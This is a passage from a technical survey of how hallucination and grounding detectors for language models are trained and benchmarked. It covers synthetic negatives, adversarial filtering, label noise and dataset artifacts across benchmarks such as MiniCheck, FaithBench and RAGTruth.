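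Many of ChatGPT's edits also introduced several kinds of error at once. Average accuracy was 59.2% on summaries with one kind of error and 74.1% on those with four, so a builder can make the test harder by allowing only one kind of error per summary. Using more generators was difficult because most models of the time rewrote the whole summary when asked for a small edit. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed the instruction.

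Giving GPT-4 the original summary alongside the edited one raised its accuracy across all ten domains from 82.4% to 88.9%. A trained detector could get similar help if the original were in its training data, which is another reason to keep all versions of an example together.

*SummExecEdit* (2024) continues this line of work with "executable" edits, which a program can apply directly to a summary. The best detector in its results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 73% accurate.

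### One claim, two documents

The training data for *MiniCheck* comes closest to the matched set of four, because the same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't. One of its two recipes starts from a claim and works like this:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences.
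4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence missing, and checks that the fact in question has lost its support.
5. The builder combines the facts into shorter claims and pairs these with the documents too.

For the library, the two sentences could be "The library closed in March 2021" and "The repairs took fourteen months." A document with only one of them doesn't support the claim that the library reopened in May 2022. A detector has to combine the two sentences, so simple word matching is less useful.

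The second recipe uses real news articles, which are more varied than documents written by GPT-4. It summarises part of an article, removes one sentence at a time from that part, and has a model check which of the summary's facts are still supported. It also pairs each summary sentence with other parts of the same article, which are on the same subject and sometimes support the sentence too.

Pairing every claim with both kinds of document doesn't by itself make length uninformative. Suppose a claim has *l* facts and the builder in the first recipe keeps every combination. There is then one complete document and 2*l* documents that each lack a sentence. A shorter claim made from *k* of the facts loses its support in 2*k* of these, so the share of its examples that are unsupported is

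2*k* / (2*l* + 1).

With three facts in the original claim, this gives 29% for claims with one fact, 57% for claims with two and 86% for the full claim. A detector could do fairly well by flagging long claims. The complete document appears only in supported examples, so the document also helps predict the label. *MiniCheck*'s checks discard some combinations, so its shares will differ, but the calculation shows why a builder should balance the labels for each claim and each document instead of only across the dataset.

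*MiniCheck*'s main test, LLM-AggreFact, consisted of ten human-labelled datasets, nearly all of them with text written by models. Adding synthetic data to the training set raised average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%. More than half of this gain may come from a better threshold, because the difference shrank to 6 points (69.1% versus 75.1%) when the researchers tuned each model's threshold on validation data.

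Another comparison used AlignScore, a detector already trained on 4.7 million examples. Training it further on 14,000 of *MiniCheck*'s examples raised its average from 70.4% to 72.7%, or from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned thresholds.

Simply asking GPT-4 for supporting and non-supporting documents worked less well, as did asking it to insert errors into summaries. Models trained on the resulting data did poorly on examples from the full procedure, and one model did worse than guessing. Those test examples were also synthetic, so the result shows that models didn't learn this kind of reasoning from the simpler prompts' data, but not how much that data would have hurt detection of natural errors.

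The full procedure still produced many doubtful labels. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each recipe, and the automatic labels matched their final decisions 80% and 78% of the time, compared with 85% and 88% for individual annotators. One disputed claim was that a couple had married in Spean Bridge, while the document said only that they lived there after marrying.

### Training from easy negatives to hard ones

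A developer can also change the order in which a detector sees its negatives. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used a *MiniCheck* model to estimate how well the source appeared to support each wrong answer. They dropped answers that scored below 0.25 as too easy, sorted the rest from lowest to highest score, and trained two small Llama models on them in that order. The resulting detectors, called HaluCheck, are unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' dataset of the same name.

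Compared with sampling the negatives at random, this raised the larger model's F1 from 0.694 to 0.759 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions with deliberately wrong answers. On HaluEval, F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.753, although another table in the paper gives 0.733 instead of 0.753.

The smaller model's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.528 to 0.664, which is about what it would have scored by flagging every answer. Its accuracy was only 52.7%. The published figures imply that about half of the test answers were wrong, and that the detector flagged roughly 95% of the wrong answers and most of the correct ones.

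None of these tests contains natural errors. The larger model also improved on three parts of HaluBench that it hadn't trained on, from an average accuracy of 54.6% to 59.2%, but GPT-4o had been asked to edit those answers. Models trained on only one dataset also did worse on the other. The one trained on HaluEval had an F1 of 0.793 on HaluEval and 0.675 on MedHallu, and the one trained on MedHallu had 0.729 on MedHallu and 0.627 on HaluEval.

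Sorting by a detector's score could also leave more label errors in the hardest part of the training data than in the rest. A "wrong" answer with a high support score may be subtly wrong, or the source may support it. A similar problem arises when builders remove easy examples from a finished test.

### Labelling natural errors with a model

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) used summarisation models of five sizes to summarise news articles, then had a much larger language model label the summaries. The errors were not inserted deliberately, so they carry no traces of a method for making them. However, the accuracy of the labels depends on the larger model.

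Experts checked 100 of these examples, half labelled supported and half unsupported, and found 89% of the labels correct. Ten of the 11 mistakes were unsupported summaries that the model had labelled supported, so a detector trained on this data may learn to miss the same errors. About two thirds of the full dataset of 1.4 million examples are labelled supported. If each label is wrong as often there as in the sample, roughly 14% of all labels would be wrong.

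Gekhman and colleagues also compared their data with four sets of synthetic negatives. One came from FactEdit, which *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) introduced for training models to correct summaries. FactEdit blanks out a phrase and fills the gap with one of a language model's less likely choices. Another, DocNLI, replaces words and sentences in summaries.

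All the detectors used the same 11-billion-parameter model and the same entailment dataset, ANLI. Each then received 100,000 more examples based on CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives average AUROC on model-written summaries labelled by humans.

| Extra training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactEdit | 0.830 | 0.740 |
| DocNLI | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
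| Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, Falsesum's data was as good as TrueTeacher's. On XSum, every kind of synthetic negative made the detector worse than using no extra data, and Falsesum's lowered AUROC by almost 0.10. Better detection of natural errors in one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee better detection in another.

TrueTeacher had an advantage in the XSum column, however. Its training articles came from CNN/DailyMail, but the models that summarised them were trained to summarise on XSum. Its detector was therefore trained on XSum-style summaries, while the others were trained mostly on edited CNN/DailyMail text.

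A further experiment separated the effect of natural text from that of better labels. With Falsesum's data, the average AUROC across the tests was 0.808. Having the large model relabel the same summaries raised it to 0.853. TrueTeacher's summaries gave 0.864 with their original labels, and 0.855 when enough labels were flipped to match Falsesum's estimated error rate.

So most of the advantage could be gained without replacing the synthetic text. Relabelling corrects mistakes and also moves failed edits into the supported class, where they work like deliberate harmless edits. A builder who already has a large set of synthetic negatives could get much of the benefit by checking the labels and keeping the harmless edits as supported examples.

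This approach suits training better than testing, because labels from a model can inflate a detector's score, as they did on Trivia+.

### How these methods compare on later tests

Most of these gains predate 2025 and involve models that are now old. More recent results mainly concern *MiniCheck*, which has a newer version with 7 billion parameters. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has grown and now includes RAGTruth, according to the dataset list in *HalluGuard* (2025).

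Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested the newer version on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. It initially ranked second among nine detectors, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After they corrected 117 labels and removed 159 ambiguous examples, it fell to fifth, with a macro F1 (the average of the two labels' F1 scores) of 81.2. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest, at 88.7, with nine worked examples in its prompt.

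The correction process may have favoured language models used as judges. A label was reviewed only if at least one of four such models disagreed with it. If all four made the same mistake as the original annotators, nobody reviewed the example, even if *MiniCheck* had got it right. The ranking excluded those four, but the remaining judges may make similar mistakes.

In Rathmayr and colleagues' 2026 comparison on RAGTruth, a *MiniCheck* model did about as well as a small LLM judge and much worse than a probe trained on RAGTruth. Careful synthetic training did not make up for the lack of labelled RAGTruth examples.

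Synthetic data still helped with multi-step reasoning. Seo, Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter detector on claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They made the unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or changing details in the claim. Compared with training on ANLI alone, this raised macro F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, two datasets that require multi-step reasoning. On the examples from LLM-AggreFact, where most errors are natural, macro F1 rose only from 80.8 to 81.1.

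## Selecting difficult examples by adversarial filtering

A test builder can collect a large pool of examples and discard the easy ones instead of writing harder negatives. Researchers call this adversarial filtering when they use a model to identify the easy examples. It reliably lowers scores, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

### The AFLite algorithm

The best-known method is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explained it in more detail and applied it to SNLI. It works as follows, with their SNLI settings in brackets:

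1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data (10%), then set that part aside.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Train a linear classifier on a random subset of the embeddings (50,000) and have it predict the labels of all the other examples. Repeat with new random subsets (64 in total).
4. Score each example by the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
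5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number (10,000), but none that score below a threshold (0.75).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining examples until fewer than 10,000 reach the threshold.

In the first pass, each SNLI example gets about 58 held-out predictions. An example with 52 correct predictions scores 0.90 and may be removed, while one with 30 correct predictions scores 0.52 and is kept.

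The table shows accuracy before and after filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings. The models were trained again on the filtered data.

| | Full SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The filter reduced the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples.

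Le Bras and colleagues took the drop as a sign that artifacts had inflated scores on the original dataset. That inference is only partly justified, because the embeddings represented the premise as well as the hypothesis and came from a model already trained to some extent on the task. AFLite could therefore remove examples that the model classified by comparing the two sentences, as well as those it classified from artifacts. In one removed example, a woman is preparing to run on a treadmill, and the hypothesis that she is preparing to sleep on it contains one of SNLI's known cues for contradiction. Another, in which a man smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles", is simply easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

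The lower hypothesis-only score suggests filtering removed some artifacts. It is hard to tell how many remain, because the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions, so chance accuracy is no longer 33%.

Results on HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts, are better evidence. On non-entailed examples whose hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, RoBERTa scored 28% after training on all of SNLI, 46% after training on a filtered third of it, and 20% after training on a random third. Filtering evidently reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut, although its score was still below the 50% expected by chance.

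### Replacing easy answers in SWAG and HellaSwag

AFLite only removes examples. An earlier method, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used to build *SWAG*, replaces easy wrong answers with harder ones. Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption and asks which of four endings comes next. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. In each round, the team trained a filter on some of the captions. In the rest, they replaced wrong endings that the filter had correctly classified as wrong with ones that it scored as more likely to be right. The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People then checked the endings.

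The filter combined four simple models that relied mainly on stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. When SWAG came out, people scored 88% and the best models under 60%. BERT soon reached 86.7%. Without the start of the caption, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% by chance. The endings still contained artifacts that the filter was too weak to detect.

A stronger filter alone would not have solved this. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the successor to SWAG, used BERT as the filter. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% when it chose among endings from SWAG's original language model, but it fell below 30% with endings from GPT, a better generator. Filtering can't remove a trace that the generation method leaves in every synthetic negative. HaluEval's selection step, which chose between two wrong answers from ChatGPT, had the same limitation.

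On the finished HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

### Writing examples to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used people instead of a filter to produce difficult examples for ANLI. Each writer received a passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's prediction after each attempt and had five or ten tries. Other people then checked the label of each hypothesis that the model got wrong. The first of the three rounds targeted BERT, and the other two targeted stronger RoBERTa models.

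One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model labelled it as entailed, but the writer and two of three checkers labelled it a contradiction.

The target model's score does not measure its ability, because the test contains only examples that fooled it. In the first round, BERT, the target model, scored 0%, while RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored 47.6%.

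### FaithBench

*FaithBench* applies adversarial filtering to grounding. Its errors occurred naturally in summaries that ten language models wrote of the same passages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on the summaries: two GPT judges, TrueTeacher, the entailment model True-NLI, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and considered only passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. After removing noisy passages, they had 750 summaries of 75 passages, which people labelled.

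The 2024 preprint by Bao, Li and colleagues says that even the best detectors had an accuracy near 50%, but the highest balanced accuracy in its results is 57.7%. The published version covers more detectors and says instead that most were near 50%. Its highest score is 62.3%, for RAGAS, a method that uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim.

Keeping only the summaries on which detectors disagree makes scores near 50% likely, however good the detectors are. With two detectors, exactly one is right on each summary, so their balanced accuracies average exactly 50%. With five, between one and four are right, so the average lies between 20% and 80%. The rule also leaves out most errors that all five detectors miss, which may be the most important ones to study.

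Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on three sets of summaries not filtered this way. The table gives their balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Helped select FaithBench | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
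| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini | No | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 58.8% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | No | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

Scores fell about as much for detectors that took no part in selecting FaithBench's examples as for those that did, so the benchmark isn't hard only for the detectors used to filter it. Filtering may not explain the whole drop, because FaithBench's summaries also come from newer models than AggreFact's, and some of its passages were written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

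The judges in the table are old, so their scores don't show how current judges would perform. Even then, o3-mini reached 84.0% when its prompt included the human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same passage. These examples may have taught it the annotators' conventions, or pointed it to mistakes that several summaries shared.

Other recent tests use models to select hard examples for related tasks. *VerifyBench* (2025) tests judges that compare an answer with a reference answer. For its harder version, its builders used five language models to find difficult cases among about 1.45 million model outputs, and people then labelled 2,000 of these cases. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes factual questions to be answered without a source. Its builders used five open-weight models to select difficult questions, which people then checked.

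### Unfair to the filtering model

A filtered test tends to be hardest for the model used to filter it. Phang and colleagues applied AFLite to four test sets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. No model ranked higher on tests filtered with that same model, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

ANLI's results show the same pattern. After training on the same data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, another language model, by 6.2 points on the first round, where the writers had tried to fool BERT. It trailed XLNet by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the second and third rounds, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

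FaithBench probably avoids much of this problem because it selects examples on which detectors disagree, rather than examples that one detector gets wrong. Using several filtering models also spreads the disadvantage, but related models may still share it. The simplest remedy is to leave the filtering models out of the ranking.

A similar circularity arises when a builder uses one signal both to find hard cases and to measure how hard they are. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides models' wrong answers into those a model repeats consistently and those that vary between samples. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on the first group and 0.80 to 0.96 on the second. Much of that gap follows from how the paper defines the groups, so it repeats the comparison on the same groups with a signal that doesn't use agreement between answers.

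### What a filtered score leaves out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that examples that current models get wrong are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A filter can remove every example of a skill that the filtering model already has, so a new model that lacks the skill loses no points. A model can also get a top score by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many.

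Suppose detectors A and B each get 100 of 1,000 examples wrong, with 20 mistakes in common. If a builder keeps only A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

Filtering with a strong model can also make model rankings mostly noise. Most of Phang and colleagues' models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, most scored between 35% and 45% and none scored higher, so a few examples could change a model's rank.

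There is still a good statistical reason to use hard examples. Bowman and Dahl point out that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller improvement takes about 100 times as many examples. If most of a test is easy, its builder pays annotators to label examples that hardly distinguish the detectors. Bao and colleagues justify their filter similarly, saying that automatic systems already catch obvious errors.

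A builder can get this benefit and still estimate ordinary performance by labelling a random sample of the discarded examples. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 responses, and a detector is right on 60% of them. If it is right on 97% of a random sample from the other 800, its estimated accuracy on the whole pool is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97% = 89.6%. Without that sample, the builder can't use the 60% to estimate accuracy on ordinary text. Similarly, GPT-4o had clear, unwanted errors in 40% of its FaithBench summaries, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often it makes mistakes in general, because FaithBench selected difficult examples.

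Filtered tests also become easier as models improve. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande when the test was released, and GPT-4 later reached 87.5%. To keep a test hard, its builders must filter it again with newer models, and scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

### Wrong labels survive the filter

An example with the wrong label looks difficult, because a model that answers correctly appears to be wrong. Filters therefore tend to keep such examples. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a filter keeps 20% of the correctly labelled ones and 80% of the others:

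| | Before | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 950 | 190 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 40 |
| Share with wrong label | 5% | 17% |

A detector that made no mistakes would score 95% on the full set and 83% on the filtered one.

Selecting examples that fool a model can also select mislabeled ones. In ANLI, the model's prediction differed from the writer's label in 18.5% of examples, but checkers confirmed the writer's label for only about half of these. For the video captions in HellaSwag, people initially chose the intended ending only 60% of the time, because the filter had selected wrong endings that sounded realistic. After several rounds of replacing those endings and dropping captions on which people disagreed, people scored 94%. BERT's accuracy on the captions also rose, from about 25% to 52%, so bad labels had probably caused much of the apparent difficulty.

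The closest evidence for grounding comes from the label review by Seo, Han and colleagues. At least one of their four language models disagreed with the original label on about 40% of the examples, or roughly 700. The researchers read the 344 for which a model had given the most convincing reasons. They found that 68 were model errors and the other 276 were the wrong labels and ambiguous examples described earlier. A "hard" test made up of all 700 or so would have been at least 39% mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with about 16% of the full set.

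The ambiguous examples also show how such a test can distort a ranking. With the original labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 on them, compared with 13.5 for a small Llama model and 30.9 for MiniCheck. On the cleaned set, o1 scored higher than both. o1 wasn't one of the four models used to select the ambiguous examples, but it probably classifies them much as those models did.

Checking labels after filtering takes less work than checking them before, since people read 230 examples in the calculation above instead of 1,000. Dropping the 40 mislabelled examples is usually better than correcting them, because the filtering model probably gets them right once they are corrected. Annotators will still disagree about some cases. In FaithBench's first round of labelling, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved only after they discussed their differences. The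 benchmark therefore has separate labels for questionable errors and for harmless additions.

*DeepFact* (2026), which tests systems that check long research reports, goes further and allows the labels to change. It argues that even experts' labels are too fragile to be a fixed standard, so it revises the test alongside the systems.

Some builders filter in the opposite direction and keep only examples that models confirm are correctly labelled. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in responses that use tools, kept the 90.6% of test examples that at least two of three language models judged correctly labelled. The published figures are inconsistent. The three judges rejected only 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of examples, so at most 3.75% could have been rejected by two or more judges, but the filter removed 9.4%.

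This kind of filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes examples that are hard for the judges, so it can inflate the scores of similar judges. *FaithLens* (2025) describes the same risk for training data. Keeping only examples where a model's answer matches the label can leave too many easy ones, so *FaithLens* also selects for variety.

### Choosing what the filter reads

A filter that uses only the response is meant to remove examples with artifacts, while a full detector, which also uses the source, is meant to remove easy examples. The table shows what each would probably do with four responses labelled "unsupported" for the library source, which says that the library opened in 1962, closed in March 2021 and reopened fourteen months later.

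| Response | Response-only filter | Full detector as filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon reopened in May 2022. | Removes it | Removes it |
| The library opened in 1975. | Keeps it | Removes it |
| The library reopened in May 2021. | Keeps it | Keeps it if the detector can't work out the date |
| The library opened again in May 2022. (wrong label) | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The second response fairly tests whether a detector reads the source, and only filtering with the full detector removes it. A drop in scores after this filtering doesn't show that the earlier scores came from artifacts, because scores would also drop if every detector had been reading the source properly. A low score also doesn't show that the artifacts are gone. *Back to Square One* (2021) notes that it is unclear how free of artifacts WinoGrande is after filtering.

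A response-only filter suits builders who want to know whether a detector checks that the source supports the response. Wang and colleagues used one for their image captions, dropping inserted errors that GPT-5.2 could find without the image. Filtering with a full detector is useful for finding cases that current detectors struggle with, to guide further work or save annotators' time. Builders should call the resulting set a hard subset and report results on it separately.

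Even a response-only filter can remove too many examples. If the builder keeps only the examples that the classifier got wrong, the cues mislead a detector. In the earlier worked example, it is better to keep all 220 examples that the classifier got wrong and a random 220 of the 780 that it got right, with equal numbers of each label.

The builder should then train a new and preferably stronger response-only classifier on the 440 examples, because BERT did well on SWAG even though SWAG's examples had passed its own filter. If the new classifier scores poorly, the examples could still contain shortcuts that depend on both texts, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code words.

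Filtering can also break up matched examples. WinoGrande's writers wrote pairs of sentences that differ slightly and have opposite answers, but AFLite often removed only one sentence from a pair. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), slightly more than half of the remaining questions have no partner. A grounding test made of matched sources and responses would lose its protection against shortcuts in the same way, so a filter should keep or remove each matched set as a whole.

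## Collecting real errors and reporting a score

Only natural errors can show how well a detector finds the mistakes that models make on their own, however carefully synthetic negatives are made. Natural errors have no traces of the methods used to generate synthetic negatives, but a test set made from them can still contain artifacts, because some tasks and questions produce far more errors than others and the labels can be wrong in systematic ways.

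### Guessing from the task

RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) argue that some detectors score highly on RAGTruth mostly because error rates differ between these tasks.

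The main detector they examined, ReDeEP, uses a language model's internal activations. Its suspicion score rises when the model's attention to the source is weak and when the layers thought to store learned knowledge contribute strongly to the output. The table shows its AUROC on responses from three models.

| Model | All tasks together | Question answering | Summarisation | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
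| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

For each model, the combined score is higher than the score on any single task. Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and passes everything else. On Llama-2-7B's responses, this rule had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP.

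The published figures imply that the test set had 150 responses per task, and that 123 of the data-to-text responses, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries contained errors. The rule therefore catches 123 of the 226 responses with errors (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 supported responses (12%), which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

AUROC compares every unsupported response with every supported one, and only 27% of those pairs come from the same task. If each response's ReDeEP score was the same in every evaluation, the table implies that ReDeEP correctly ranked about 80% of pairs from different tasks, but only 55% of pairs from the same task.

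This doesn't prove that ReDeEP detects which task an input comes from. A probe could separate data-to-text inputs from the others perfectly, so the activations contain that information, but ReDeEP may not use it. Its scores on two of Llama-2-13B's tasks also suggest that it has some real ability to find errors.

Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth did poorly on other data. ReDeEP tuned on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.50 on Dolly, another set of labelled model responses, compared with 0.62 when Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on Dolly. Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. However, the SQuAD answers were also labelled differently, by a language model that compared them with reference answers instead of checking them against the source. All five detectors use internal activations, so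 the result may not apply to LLM judges or entailment classifiers.

Trivia+ has a similar weakness. Its error rate varies across its five source datasets, from 14% for questions about COVID-19 to 50% for those from DROP. Ranking the answers by source dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66. A fine-tuned detector could learn to do this, and the one Chen and colleagues trained scored 0.777.

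### Guessing from the question

The question alone can also help predict the label. Seo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that such cues can change which detector looks best. They compared a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations with a simpler signal, the model's confidence when told to answer in one word. The table shows AUROC on ParaRel.

| | Original split | No subject in both training and test data |
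|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| One-word confidence | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe's large lead on the original split disappeared when the test covered new subjects. The confidence score's performance didn't fall, probably because a single number can hold little information about the subject.

Some question-side cues come from incomplete answer keys. If the key gives only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as a mistake, even though he worked in both. Questions about people's fields then seem to produce many errors, and a detector can learn to flag answers to those questions. The form of the question matters too. When Seo and colleagues removed questions with only two possible answers from HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

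These models answered without a source, but researchers can test a trained grounding detector the same way, on subjects and question types that its training data didn't include.

### Labels that depend on length

An automatic labelling method can create an artifact without any change to the responses. Many studies of question answering label an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *s* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, then

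ROUGE-L = 2*s* / (*m* + *n*).

A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer for the Harlow Street library is "May 2022". The correct answer "The library reopened in May 2022 after fourteen months of repair work" has 12 words and scores 4/14 = 0.29, so the rule labels it as a hallucination. The wrong answer "May 2021" scores 2/4 = 0.50 and counts as correct.

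Long answers therefore tend to get the label "hallucination" whether or not they are wrong, which helps any detector whose score rises with length. *The Illusion of Progress* measured the effect by scoring the same detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

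With the new labels, all six detectors had lower average scores on Mistral's answers, but three had higher averages on Llama's, some only slightly. The evidence that the new labels are better comes from 200 answers that people checked, deliberately chosen to include many on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed. Both methods found 96% of the wrong answers, but 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled as wrong really were wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L.

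Several detectors' scores correlated strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across repeated answers, the correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised AUROC, measured against ROUGE-L labels, from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new claims.

### How reliable human labels are

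Human labels avoid this problem but have others. For Trivia+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to label each sentence of an answer. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the team removed the least accurate annotators and had three people label each item.

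Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, but that figure would have been at least 92% if their mistakes had been independent. They evidently found some of the same cases difficult, so adding votes will correct fewer mistakes than it would if annotators erred independently.

Combining sentence labels can also magnify mistakes, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unsupported. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of supported sentences as unsupported, a fully supported answer with five sentences has a 23% chance of being mislabeled (1 − 0.95⁵).

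Chen and colleagues also selected their questions to find more errors per hour of annotation, keeping those for which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. The answers are still natural, but the 35% error rate can't be used to estimate how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions. The selection also excludes errors that closely resemble the right answer, such as "May 2021" for "May 2022".

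To check whether selection had made the errors easier to detect, the team compared detectors on answers with overlap scores below 0.01 and answers with overlap scores from 0.01 to 0.1. AUROC differed by at most about 0.05, which they took as a sign that selection hadn't had this effect. For two of the three detectors, AUROC was lower in the group with more overlap. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how hard the excluded errors would have been to detect.

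RAGTruth's annotators seem to have missed many errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole test set. They used a language model to find 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original ones, and two of the researchers judged each response. The review found 1.68 times as many unsupported responses as before, raising their share of the set from 35% to about 59%.

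If the review only added error labels, a detector that agreed perfectly with the new labels would flag 36% of the responses originally labeled supported, so its balanced accuracy on the old labels would be only about 82%. A detector's score could therefore drop by 15 points or more between a clean synthetic test and RAGTruth, even if it found natural errors as easily as synthetic ones.

The new labels may also contain errors. The reviewers mostly didn't review responses where the language model agreed with the original label, though a check of 70 such responses found over 98% of the labels correct. The reviewers also developed the detector that did best on the new labels.

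Language models can be much stricter than RAGTruth's annotators. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three LLM judges reported hallucinations in 74%, 78% and 98% of 176 answers that the annotators had marked as clean. The results don't show how often the judges were right, but the gap between the third judge and the other two means at least one judge made many mistakes or used a different standard.

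### What OpenHalDet standardises

Test procedure can affect a detector's score as much as the data can. The probe SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.46 on RAGTruth in PARALLAX. In Dubanowska and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.57 on question answering and 0.75 on all tasks together.

To remove such differences, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets with one procedure. For each dataset, every detector receives the same prompts and model responses, and detectors that need several samples share those too. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the test leaves out abstentions. Every dataset is split into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test examples, and the main metric is AUROC.

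Because models write new responses to each dataset's questions, the errors are natural even for questions taken from HaluEval. Scores also depend heavily on the model that wrote the responses. On RAGTruth, a probe called PRISM had an AUROC of 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 with Qwen3-8B.

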